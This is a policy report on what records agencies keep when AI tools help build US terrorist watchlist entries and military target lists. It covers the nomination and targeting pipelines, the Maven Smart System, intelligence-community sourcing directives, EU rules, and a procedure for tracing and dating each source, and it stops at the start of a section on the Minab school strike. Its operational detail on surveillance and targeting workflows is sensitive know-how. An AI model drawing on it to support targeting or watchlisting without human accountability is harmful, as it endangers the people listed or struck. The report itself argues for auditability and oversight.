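# Source records for AI-assisted targeting and watchlisting decisions

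## How watchlisting and targeting decisions are made, and where AI enters

Governments keep lists of people they suspect of terrorism, and armed forces keep lists of places and people they may attack. Analysts and officers build both kinds of list from reports, images, intercepted messages and database entries. AI systems now search, translate, sort and summarize some of that material before a human reads it. An inspector general, a judge, a military investigator or an analyst doing a periodic review may later have to check one of the decisions. To do so, they need to be able to find the material it was based on, even a year after the decision.

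In this report, a *source* is any item of information on which a judgment depends, such as a report, an image or an intercept. Its *provenance* is its history: where it originated, when, and what people or programs have done to it since. An intercepted phone call, for example, may reach an analyst only after one program has transcribed it, another has translated it and a third has summarized it. Each step is part of the summary's provenance and can introduce an error. The *decision record* is everything that agencies keep about one watchlisting or targeting decision, including the sources, the inputs and outputs of any AI system, what the humans did, and later corrections. Its parts are usually spread across different databases, often in different agencies and at different levels of classification.

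### From a nomination to the Terrorist Watchlist

The US Terrorist Watchlist, officially the Terrorist Screening Dataset, is the government's consolidated list of identities for screening. In August 2024 it included about 1.1 million people, fewer than 6,000 of whom were US persons (citizens, nationals and lawful permanent residents). Much of what the public knows about how people are added to the list comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, particularly its August 2025 report *Terrorist Watchlist*.

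Watchlisting starts with a *nomination*, a request by an intelligence or federal law enforcement agency to add, change or remove a person's entry. The agency supplies identifying details (names, dates of birth, fingerprints, photographs) and *derogatory information*, which is offered as evidence that the person is connected to terrorism.

If the connection is to international terrorism, the nomination goes to the National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC), part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. NCTC keeps identifying details and derogatory information together in a classified repository, the Terrorist Identities Datamart Environment (TIDE). It passes eligible nominations to the FBI-administered Threat Screening Center, called the Terrorist Screening Center in older documents. In purely domestic cases, only the FBI may investigate and nominate, and it keeps its supporting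 material in Sentinel, its case-management system. The Threat Screening Center makes the final decision on both kinds of nomination.

An entry in TIDE does not by itself mean that the person is on the watchlist. *The Terrorist Watchlist*, by the Congressional Research Service, put TIDE at about 2.5 million identities in October 2020, well above the watchlist's size four years later. Officials do not always keep the two separate. They told Fox News that NCTC had added more than 85,000 identities to the terrorist database in 2025, but one of them also described the same 85,000 as people "put on the watchlist". Many were added after the government designated drug cartels and gangs as terrorist organizations. ODNI's *NCTC Supports Law Enforcement, Disrupts FTO-Designated Cartels and Gangs* (2025) reports more than 21,000 additions in the first month of that effort. If all 85,000 were added to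 the watchlist and nobody was removed, the watchlist would have grown by nearly 8 percent. The 2024 total is therefore probably out of date, though nobody outside government can say by how much.

The Threat Screening Center exports the watchlist in subsets. The subset determines what happens to the person.

| Subset | Who is in it | What a US person may experience |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People who meet the reasonable suspicion standard (articulable facts, not a guess or hunch) and also pose a threat of specified kinds of terrorist violence | Airlines may not carry them to, from or over the United States |
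| Selectee List | People who meet the standard and further criteria that the government keeps secret | Enhanced airport screening, and possibly an air marshal on the flight |
| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the Selectee criteria | Possibly the same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | People who meet the standard only; this is the default subset | For permanent residents, refusal of citizenship or of entry |
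| Watchlist exceptions | People who do not meet the standard but have a connection to someone who is a known or suspected terrorist | Loss of expedited airport screening; for permanent residents, closer immigration checks |

These exports contain identities but not the derogatory information, which stays in TIDE, in Sentinel and in the files of the nominating agency. For example, a local police officer might run a driver's name during a traffic stop through the National Crime Information Center, the FBI database that police across the country query, and get a possible match. The officer is then instructed to contact the Threat Screening Center, according to GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2026). The officer does not learn the reasons for the entry from this exchange, but knows to approach with caution and, under FBI instructions, not to tell the driver about any watchlist status.

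The split is understandable. The watchlist is unclassified, though sensitive, so that people without security clearances can use it, and the government holds that disclosing a person's status could expose sources and methods. But the split also means that the people who act on an entry cannot check it. A reviewer who starts from a missed flight or a refused visa has to work backward through the screening agency and the Threat Screening Center to TIDE or Sentinel, and from there to the original reporting.

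Whether anyone tests the original reporting as a nomination moves forward is disputed. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the system, argues that NCTC largely defers to the nominating agencies and that the screening center has historically accepted nearly every nomination it received. In its view, the screening center mainly confirms that others followed the procedure. The Brennan Center acknowledges that the depth of the periodic reviews is not public. Its view is therefore partly an inference from acceptance rates, which could also be high because agencies nominate carefully. Still, a later reviewer should not treat several layers of approval as several independent checks of the facts.

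GAO describes how watchlist entries go wrong. The derogatory information turns out to be inaccurate, somebody puts an innocent traveler's identifiers into a suspect's record, or circumstances change, for example because a person breaks with the suspect who was the reason for the entry. A reviewer needs the source itself to catch inaccurate information, and a history of who added each identifier and from which document to catch a misplaced one. Reviewers can detect changed circumstances only if each item has a date.

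### From a database entry to an approved target

A military target also usually starts as a database entry. US intelligence analysts describe foreign facilities, forces and other potential targets in shared databases, and they give each fixed installation an identifier from a catalog called the Basic Encyclopedia. The student guide to joint targeting from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the senior officers of the US armed forces, covers one of these databases, the Modernized Integrated Database. An entry at this stage records that a thing exists and what analysts believe it to be, but does not authorize any action.

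The next stage is target development. A separate Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction sets standards for it at basic, intermediate and advanced levels. Roughly, analysts first identify and locate the target, then establish what it does for the enemy and why striking it would matter, and finally determine exactly where to aim. The results go into a target folder.

The proposal then goes through vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence analysts assess whether the supporting intelligence is accurate. In validation, the commander's staff assess, with advice from military lawyers, whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. Staff also compare the proposal with a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals, schools and mosques, but this check can miss places that the list omits or records incorrectly.

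Targets that pass are then ranked. A joint targeting coordination board, whose role is defined in Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) doctrine, brings together the parts of the force that want to strike or that a strike might affect. The commander, or an officer with delegated authority, approves the list. For air attacks, planners then choose weapons, assign aircraft and issue an air tasking order, the daily schedule of missions. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, puts the lead time of this cycle at 72 hours. Targets that appear at short notice go through a faster version of the same steps.

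At the end of this process, an aircrew or missile crew receives a location, a weapon and a time. Much like the police officer at the roadside, they do not see the intelligence behind the order, which stays in the databases and the target folder. They cannot tell from the coordinates whether a building's use has changed since an analyst last looked at it. An agency can limit further harm from a wrong watchlist entry by removing it, but after a wrong strike, the record can only be used to investigate what happened and prevent a repeat.

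### Where AI enters

AI enters watchlisting and targeting at many points, mostly early, when people gather information and narrow it down, but it does not replace either process. The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, a US military program that the company Palantir produces. Its ancestor, Project Maven, began in 2017 with image recognition software that sorted through drone footage of the Middle East for possible militant hideouts.

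Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco class the present system as a decision support system, software that takes in all kinds of data, organizes them, generates information suited to each user and automates some of the steps that carry out a decision. The data can include sensor reports, imagery, intelligence reports, social media, purchased data and military chat. This mixture makes a reviewer's work harder, because satellite images and chat messages differ greatly in how long they are kept and how easily they can be dated.

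Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described Maven's role in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026 (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). By his account, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It identified the friendly unit best placed to strike a target and proposed a course of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. Users could also list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could process damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes.

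The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Klare cites critics who accept that officers review the targets but fear the review becomes a formality at this speed. It is unclear whether AI had any part in the campaign's most notorious error, the strike on a school in Minab.

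Maven's use has also spread beyond specialists. By 2025 it had 20,000 active users, according to the director of the intelligence agency for imagery and mapping. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that more than 100,000 personnel used it by September 2026. The same month, the Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analyzing data, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Consolidation could help a reviewer by leaving fewer places to search, but it could equally make review harder if the single system keeps the merged picture without a record of which feed supplied which part.

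Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a team of 20 in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven in 2022 to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. That comparison measures staffing, not accuracy, but it matters for record-keeping. A team of 20 has to rely on written records for most of what some of the 2,000 would have remembered, such as where a coordinate came from.

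Evidence on accuracy is scarce and not encouraging. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) examined strikes in Somalia during Maven's early use and found no evidence for its advocates' claim that it reduced harm. The monitoring group Airwars published the same analysis under the title *Maven's dawn*. A rise in deaths after a tool is introduced does not show that the tool caused it, since the pace and purpose of a campaign can change at the same time. To determine the tool's effect, an investigator would need a decision record showing which strikes relied on it and for what.

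The public evidence on watchlisting is thinner. MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025* reports that the FBI listed 50 uses of AI for 2025, up from 19 a year earlier. Nine of the 50 are high-impact law enforcement uses, including identity verification, matching of fingerprints or faces across large datasets, and translation. Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI biometrics boom is accelerating but paperwork isn’t keeping up* adds transcription, summarization and triage, the sorting of material by urgency. In September 2026 the bureau's deputy director said it was turning to AI to identify threats and act on them faster, according to CBS News' *FBI using AI to zero in on threats faster, deputy director says*. These accounts concern the bureau as a whole and don't show that AI writes nominations. But a nomination draws on translated messages, matched identities and summarized files,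 so an AI error in any of those can reach the watchlist even if neither NCTC nor the screening center uses AI.

Drafting is the newest stage at which AI enters. It uses *language models*, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This training enables them to summarize, translate, answer questions and write reports. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time the year before. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects that year. The agency plans assistants that will draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts with its standards. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further than Defense One's account of Ellis's remarks, describing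 a report produced with no human involvement. According to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, Ellis also stressed that humans will continue to make the important decisions.

The coverage does not connect that first report with any watchlist entry or strike. Such a report could still contribute to either, because intelligence agencies nominate people to the watchlist and their reports feed target development. Once a model-written report enters a database, a later analyst can cite it like any other. The analyst's source is then the report, and the underlying evidence is at least one step further back.

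That step is hard with a language model alone, because its text comes partly from what the user gave it and partly from patterns it absorbed in training, and a reader can't tell from the wording which is which. The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which the system searches a chosen collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to the model, which writes its answer from them. An agency can store the passages and show them beside the answer so that the reviewer can check it against them, but the model may still misread a passage or write something that no passage supports.

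The model behind a system can change as well. Maven has included Anthropic's language model Claude since late 2024. In 2026 the Trump administration ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools after the company refused to lift its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The military recruited OpenAI and others in its place. A reviewer could not tell from a record that names only "Maven" which company's model had produced a given list.

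### Retrieving a source, explaining a model, justifying a decision

People who ask for an "explainable" or "accountable" AI system may mean quite different things. Suppose a model summarizes a file and writes that a man traveled to a certain region in May, and an analyst relies on this sentence in a nomination. The sentence is a *claim*, a single statement that someone can check.

Retrieving the source means producing the item the claim came from, such as a border-crossing record, in the version that existed at the time. Explaining the model means showing how its inputs and inner workings led it to write that sentence or rank this man above another. Justifying the decision means showing that the trip, together with everything else known about him, met the standard for putting him on the list.

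Success at one of these does not guarantee the others. The agency may find the border record and discover that it concerns another man of the same name, so the record no longer justifies the decision. Engineers may correctly explain why a model ranked a building highly, even though the database entry behind the ranking was ten years old. Or the decision may have been right but the border record lost, so the reviewer can neither confirm nor overturn the decision with any confidence.

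Of the three, retrieval depends least on unresolved scientific and legal questions. Researchers still can't fully explain why a large model produced a particular sentence, and careful people disagree about whether the facts met a legal standard. Keeping the border record, and a working link to it from the sentence, mostly requires deciding in advance to do so. A reviewer who has the record can judge the claim about May without knowing anything about the model.

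## What current rules require the record to contain

No single US rule specifies everything that the record of a watchlisting or strike decision must contain. Most rules on sources come from intelligence analysis, where they help readers judge how far to trust a report. Watchlisting policy and the law of war set standards for the decision itself but don't specify what anyone must write down. An agency can therefore follow every applicable rule and still be unable to produce the border record behind a watchlist nomination.

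### When an analyst must cite a source

The main sourcing rule is Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It dates from January 2015 and binds the intelligence community, the US agencies and offices that collect and analyze intelligence. One of its purposes is to let readers find and retrieve the sources behind an assessment.

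An analyst must cite a source whenever the text names it directly ("according to ...") or a judgment, estimate, alternative hypothesis or stated level of confidence depends on it. For example, an analyst might assess that the man who traveled to a certain region in May joined an armed group. If that assessment depends on the trip, the analyst must cite the border-crossing record. If the trip is only background, the analyst may list the record separately as an optional reference or leave it out.

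Each citation is a numbered endnote with these elements:

- the classification marking of the endnote itself
- the originator, author, producer or owner of the information
- an identifier that lets a reader locate and retrieve the source without ambiguity
- the title, with volume and issue number if there are any
- the date of issue, publication or posting, or the date of access if nobody knows when the item went online
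- the page number, where there is one
- the classification of the information that the analyst took from the source
- the overall classification of the source
- a *source descriptor*, a short account of whatever affects the source's quality or credibility, such as its age, its access, its possible bias or the risk of deception (optional here if the main text already has one)

Readers find a source mainly by its originator and identifier. An analyst may omit elements to keep an endnote from being more highly classified than the text it supports, as long as enough remains for someone with the right access to find the source.

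The date element shows when a report was issued, even if the information in it is much older. A report issued in March, for example, can describe a building as it stood years earlier. The analyst should flag a large gap in the source descriptor, but a hurried reader or a program that compares dates may miss it there.

Analysts should also cite the most original source that presents the information in a form suitable for analysis. If programs transcribed, translated and summarized an intercepted call, the most original source is the audio. An analyst who doesn't speak the language can't use the audio, so the translated transcript would probably qualify. The summary would not qualify if the transcript is available. By the same logic, an analyst should not cite an AI-written report for a fact that the report took from another source. But this provision uses "should", while most of the provisions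 around it use "shall".

When a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation leaves no time for sourcing, an agency may send out a product without it. The agency must then reissue the product with full sourcing as soon as feasible and within 30 days. It can also request an exemption for a whole type of product if it expects mission-critical circumstances to prevent compliance every time.

Thirty days is a reasonable limit for a paper on a foreign government's intentions, but it is very long in an air campaign. At the average pace that the White House reported for the war against Iran, US forces would strike about 10,000 targets before citations for the first day's strikes were due. The directive may not cover the intelligence behind those strikes at all.

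### What the 2024 standard added for AI

ICD 206 does not mention AI. ODNI partly addressed this omission on December 2, 2024, when it signed Intelligence Community Standard (ICS) 206-01, on citing publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence. According to Federal News Network, ICS 206-01 replaced a 2017 standard that was not public. The new standard is unclassified, and ODNI (2025) lists it in its public database of official statements.

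Zubic's *ICS 206–01*, a checklist for practitioners, gives the fields that an analyst must document for an AI-assisted source:

- the name of the tool or system
- performance metrics, such as precision (the share of the tool's hits that are correct) and recall (the share of the true cases that it finds)
- the origin of the training data
- the model version and relevant parameters

A citation for generative AI output should also include the prompt. The standard's sample descriptor, which Babel Street's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces, names a platform and quotes a prompt asking for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*.

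These fields help a reviewer judge the tool but are much less help in finding the evidence. Pangea Research, which explains the standard to analysts outside government, points out that the standard covers the prompt and settings because changing either can meaningfully change the same model's results. But even a reviewer who has every field may get different text on a second attempt. In the Beijing example, the sources for any claim about the city's history would be particular magazine articles, none of which the descriptor identifies. An analyst who follows ICD 206 should look up those articles and cite them. Zubic's list also omits the model's output and any passages the system retrieved before writing it.

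The standard does better on data that several parties have handled. As Pangea Research describes it, when a provider is not the original source, the citation should include who created or owns the data, where it is hosted, and what anyone added or changed. This would matter for the purchased data in Maven, because a broker's feed of phone locations may combine data from several apps with the broker's own guesses about who lives where, and a reviewer needs to be able to tell the guesses from the app data.

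The standard's scope is a little unclear. MeriTalk says it applies to all-source and multi-intelligence products as well as stand-alone open-source ones. But it concerns public and commercial information, so a model that summarizes intercepted calls on a classified network appears to fall outside it. Its force is also weaker than the word "standard" suggests. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, Jason Barrett, the ODNI official responsible for open-source work, called it "guidance" and a foundation for later updates. But ICD 206 is binding and provides for such standards to fill in its details, so an agency could not easily justify ignoring one.

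ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to AI on classified material. Agencies must keep data traceable between AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". Where relevant, they must design and deploy AI so that staff can comply with ICD 206. They must also be able to audit their AI systems and must enter each model in a registry. Unless operational or security reasons prevent it, they must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive.

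This rule comes closer than any other US rule to requiring a link from a model's sentence to the passage behind it. But it applies only where tracing is "practicable", which leaves a large exception. An engineer could say that tracing is impracticable because the system stores no retrieved passages, even if someone chose not to store them. A specification should therefore define "practicable" before anyone buys the system.

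It is also unclear how much of Maven the directive covers. The directive applies to AI that intelligence agencies develop, acquire or use, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has a role in Maven. But it may not apply when an Army corps uses the same software to select targets, because the corps is not an intelligence agency.

According to PolicyRisk's summary, a federal statute also requires intelligence agencies' AI policies to include standards for audit documentation and for documenting synthetic or augmented training data. These standards concern a model over its lifetime, so they would not show what it retrieved about a particular person on a particular day.

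All these directives seem to remain in force, though this is not certain. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still includes ICD 206, ICS 206-01 and ICD 505. It marks two directives as withdrawn in January 2025, but neither is about sourcing or AI. However, ODNI's archived list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, carries a notice that the policies are under review for compliance with executive direction.

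### What the sourcing rules miss

ICD 206 applies only to "covered analytic products", which are types of product that agencies propose and ODNI adds to a central list. An agency's analysts create these products for readers outside the agency, to convey analytic assessments based mainly on intelligence reports, diplomatic reports or public information.

ICD 206 does not mention watchlist nominations or target folders. A nomination could fit the definition, because it goes to another agency and often rests on intelligence reports, and because the definition extends to compilations and databases. But a nomination is a request to change a watchlist entry, and the person who drafts it may work in an operational unit. For target folders, the provision on urgent products gives unit-level military operations as an example of when sourcing may have to wait, which suggests that the directive was meant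 to cover some products for such operations. Neither point settles the matter, since coverage depends on the listing. Anyone specifying a record should assume that ICD 206 excludes both until the agency can point to the entry in the listing that includes them.

When a nomination quotes a finished intelligence report and identifies it, a reader can find the underlying sources through the report's endnotes. A nomination that draws directly on raw messages, or on an AI summary of them, gives the reader no such endnotes.

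ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, governs every analytic product of the intelligence community. Analysts must identify the sources and methods behind their judgments, separate reported information from their own assumptions, assess plausible alternatives, and acknowledge significant contrary information. The directive excludes purely law enforcement information but covers intelligence inside a law enforcement file. This exclusion leaves a gap in domestic cases, where only the FBI nominates people for the watchlist and much of the supporting material may come from criminal investigations.

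McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, recommended amending the analytic standards to address AI tools. The amendments to ICD 203 since 2015 cover matters such as an ombuds office and annual training, and the directive's text does not mention AI.

Neither directive requires a full record of the sources an analyst saw and rejected. Suppose a search returns 40 items about a building, and the analyst cites three that describe it as a weapons depot. One of the other 37 is a recent photograph with a playground in it. ICD 203 requires the analyst to mention the photograph if they think it is significant. If they dismiss it or never open it, the finished product doesn't show that it existed. The optional references in ICD 206 don't fill this gap, because analysts aren't allowed to use them solely to show how widely they searched.

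That restriction makes sense for a document that busy people have to read, and it applies only to the document, so the agency may keep the list of 40 separately. A reviewer would need that list to determine whether anyone could have known about the playground, but neither ICD 203 nor ICD 206 requires the agency to keep it. AI makes the lack of a requirement more serious because a ranking program may place the photograph so low in the results that no one ever looks at it and decides to reject it.

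### The standards for the decision itself

The test for most watchlist entries is reasonable suspicion. It resembles the test in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which the US Supreme Court allowed a police officer to stop and frisk someone based on specific facts and reasonable inferences from them. The US government's 2013 watchlisting guidance, which The Intercept published in 2014, requires a nominator to rely on articulable intelligence or information. Together with rational inferences, and considering all the circumstances, this must reasonably warrant the conclusion that the person is or has been knowingly engaged in terrorism or in preparing or aiding it. Guesses and hunches are not enough, but "irrefutable evidence or concrete facts are not necessary".

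Because the facts must be "articulable," a nomination that states no facts fails the test on its face. But this does not require the nominator to provide a source. "He traveled to X in May" is an articulable fact whether or not the border record is attached, and a second official who reads only that sentence can find the standard met, even if the sentence came from a model that confused two men of the same name.

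A model's score is harder to fit into the test. If a model rates a man as high risk and nobody can give the facts behind the score, the nominator seems to have only a hunch. The agency could argue that a score from a model with a strong track record is itself good evidence, like an alert from a reliable drug-sniffing dog, but it would need evidence of how often the model is right about people like him. That is a reason to keep performance figures as well as sources.

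Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military and not civilian or specially protected. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to verify targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the protocol.

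Many states understand "feasible" as what is practicable given the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. Less is therefore feasible for officers under fire than for planners with three days. Investigators have to judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time.

Article 57 does not require anyone to write the checks down, but an investigator can hardly apply it without a record. To decide whether planners did everything feasible about the building with the playground, the investigator needs to know which checks they made, when they made them, and which they could have made but did not. The record has to include more than citations, because a citation to the image an analyst used doesn't show whether the same database held a newer one.

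### The Pentagon's "traceable" principle

In February 2020 the Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which it reaffirmed in a 2021 memorandum. Under the third, "traceable", relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its developers built it and how it operates, aided by auditable methods, data sources and documentation.

The traceability principle is mainly about understanding a system. An office could comply by thoroughly documenting Maven's training data and testing, even if it couldn't trace a single coordinate in a target folder to its source. The reference to auditable data sources could be read more strictly, but the words "relevant" and "appropriate" largely let the office applying the principle choose how to read it.

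On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that puts speed first but does not abolish the department's AI principles. Defense One (2026) reported that the six-page document omits any mention of ethical use and casts suspicion on the idea of AI responsibility. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October, still defines the department's "Responsible AI" approach as the one that implements the principles. GAO also records that the strategy gave the term a new emphasis, unrelated to tracing, on models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

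The principle also has few staff to support it. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office overseeing responsible use had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026. The department counted 378 uses of AI that month. Comparing the two figures is a little unfair to the office, because the individual services and agencies do most of the implementing.

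Pentagon organizations vary in how they apply the Responsible AI tenets. GAO asked 10 of them about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said that no requirement for the project matched the tenets, and in three they were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten selected projects can't establish a rate for the whole department, but they show that a reviewer can't infer from the tenets that a given system keeps any particular record. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reports that officials acknowledge that projects don't always follow the guidelines closely.

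### How European rules compare

The EU's AI Act has something that the US rules lack, a general duty to build logging into certain systems. Article 12 requires that high-risk AI systems can automatically record events throughout their lifetime. High-risk uses include several in policing, migration and border control. For remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a street camera, the Act sets minimum contents:

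- the start and end of each use
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last item goes beyond ICD 206, which does not require a record of who checked a source. The third item has the same weakness as the American rules, because it preserves only the searches that found somebody.

The Act would not cover most of the decisions at issue here. Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a company. This excludes an army's targeting software and an intelligence service's watchlisting tool, though the Act can apply to the tool if police or border officers also use it for their ordinary work. The logging duty also does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment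 had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The technical details are still being developed, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* describes a draft European standard on logging for AI systems in any sector.

The EU's highest court went further than the Act on one point in Case C-817/19, decided in June 2022. The case concerned passenger name records, the booking data that airlines hold. An EU directive lets national authorities compare these records with databases and with "pre-determined criteria" to find people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged Belgium's law implementing the directive.

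The Court of Justice upheld the directive but read it narrowly. It held that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them, or the weight it gives them, without human intervention or review. It also reasoned that such technology might be too opaque for anyone to understand why a program produced a match, which could deprive the passenger of an effective remedy in court. A human must review each match individually, and the authorities must keep documentation of the processing, including that review. In 2018 and 2019, human review found the automated match wrong for at least five of every six people identified.

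How much machine learning this rules out is debatable. A model trained once and then frozen does not change its own criteria in use, so the first part of the Court's reasoning may not apply to it. The second part still applies if nobody can explain why the model picked out a passenger. Retrieving the booking record alone would not satisfy the Court, because that record does not explain the match. For systems that flag people, the record therefore also needs the criteria in force on the day and their weights, or the closest equivalent the technology allows.

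### Whether full sourcing slows urgent work

An officer might fairly object that operations don't leave time for this much documentation. A mobile missile launcher can move while an analyst writes endnotes, and the delay may lead to deaths on the officer's own side. ICD 203 includes timeliness among its standards, alongside sound sourcing. Filling in each extra field also takes up the attention of the few people on a targeting team, who might do more good by looking at the newest image again.

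The objection is strongest against the parts of a record that a human has to write. Describing a source's reliability, or explaining why two reports conflict, takes thought, and ICD 206 is right to let it wait in an emergency. The objection is much weaker against the parts that software can save automatically. A program that has just fetched an image already has its identifier, its version and the time, and storing them adds little or nothing to the officer's work. Designing the system, storing the records and protecting a log that any foreign spy would value take real effort and money, but they don't add work in the minutes before a strike.

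Most of these decisions are also less rushed than the objection suggests. Planned air targets go through a 72-hour cycle, and a watchlist entry may last for years. In these cases, approval could reasonably wait for a missing source identifier. When troops are under fire, approval should not wait, and the system should save what it can and mark the rest as missing. The 30-day grace period then becomes a deadline for the written explanation, while the identifiers are recorded from the start.

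### Minimum fields

In the table, "required" means a rule requires the field for at least some products or systems, and the last column gives the limits. "Inferred" means none of the US rules above clearly requires the field, but a reviewer would need it. Entries that rest on ICD 206 should count as inferred for nominations and target folders unless the agency can show that the directive covers them.

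| Field | Status | Basis and limits |
|---|---|---|
| The facts that support the decision, as separate claims | Required in part | Reasonable suspicion needs articulable facts; no rule requires one claim per entry |
| The source on which each judgment depends | Required | ICD 206, covered analytic products only |
| Originator and unambiguous identifier of each source | Required | ICD 206, same limit |
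| Date of issue | Required | ICD 206, same limit |
| Date of the underlying observation or event | Required in part | ICD 206, in the source descriptor, when it differs significantly from the date of publication |
| Quality and credibility of each source | Required | ICD 206 and ICD 203 |
| Original source and each later change to the data | Required in part | ICD 206 prefers the most original source; ICS 206-01 covers third-party public and commercial data |
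| The source in the version that the analyst or system used | Required in part | ICD 206, for sources that change, vanish or have no systematic storage; retention periods vary |
| Name, version, settings and performance of the AI tool | Required in part | ICS 206-01, for public and commercial information |
| Prompt | Required in part | ICS 206-01, in its sample citation for generative AI |
| Notice that AI produced or substantially influenced the data | Required | ICD 505, with operational and security exceptions |
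| Passages that the system retrieved, and its full output | Inferred | ICD 505 requires traceability only as far as practicable |
| Criteria and weights in force when a system flagged a person | Inferred | The EU ruling on passenger data points the same way |
| Significant contrary information | Required | ICD 203, except for purely law enforcement information |
| Sources found but not used, with the reason if a human rejected them | Inferred | Needed to judge whether an error was avoidable |
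| Checks made to verify a target, with times | Inferred | Article 57 requires the checks but no record of them |
| Who approved the decision, and what they saw | Inferred | The EU's AI Act will require the names of verifiers for biometric matches |
| Later corrections, and who received them | Inferred | Needed to find copies that are still wrong |

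## Identifying, dating and tracing each source

Many of the fields in the table above describe a single source, so an agency has to fill them in separately for each source behind a decision. A reviewer checking the claim about a man's trip in May needs to find the version of the border-crossing record that the analyst saw, trace it back to whoever first recorded the crossing, and know how old the information was when the analyst relied on it.

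### The procedure for one source

The procedure has four steps, and software can do most of the work when someone first opens the source:

1. Assign an identifier that never changes and that nobody will reuse for another item.
2. Store a copy of the exact version used, or point to a copy that nobody can overwrite.
3. Record which item this one came from, do the same for that item, and continue back to the original observation.
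4. Record separately when the event happened, when someone or something observed it, when someone entered it in the database, and when someone last checked it.

File names and folder paths make poor identifiers because staff rename and move files. An identifier for a place doesn't reliably identify a source either, because a military installation can keep the same Basic Encyclopedia number while analysts rewrite the description stored under it. If a target folder cites only that number, a reviewer will see the current entry, which may differ from the one the planners read.

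Storing a copy solves this problem for database entries, web pages and anything else that changes. But an intercept from a sensitive source becomes less secure each time someone copies it into another file. The record can instead point to the owning agency's copy and include a *hash*, a short value computed from a file's contents that changes if the contents change. The reviewer can recompute the hash to confirm that the agency has produced the same file. A hash can't bring back a deleted file, so the agency also has to commit to keeping the file for a stated period.

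The entry for each version of an intercepted phone call points to the version it came from, back to the original audio. Often a source can't be traced back that far, for instance when a foreign government passes on a report without naming its informant. The analyst should then write "origin unknown", because a blank could also mean that nobody looked.

### Why one date is not enough

Suppose a satellite photographed a barracks in June 2012, an analyst described it in a database in January 2015, and a colleague confirmed the entry in March 2025. Soldiers moved in before the photograph, but nobody knows when. If the database displays only the latest date, the entry looks recent, although its newest evidence is from 2012. The date fields should accept ranges and unknowns, such as "before June 2012", so that nobody has to invent a date.

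The date of the last check is the easiest to misread, because a check can mean ordering a new photograph or just rereading the entry and clicking a button. The record should therefore name who checked and what evidence they used. If they used nothing new, the information is still as old as the last observation. Moving entries between databases can cause a similar problem if the new system stamps every entry with the date of the move.

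On a watchlist, the time between an event and the report of it matters most. An informant who says in 2026 that a man belonged to an armed group may be describing 2015. Past involvement can still meet the reasonable suspicion standard, but it is much weaker evidence of whether he is a threat now.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab during lessons. A preliminary US military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, reports that between 170 and 264 students were in the building and that three missiles hit it, while a UN fact-finding mission counted two missiles.

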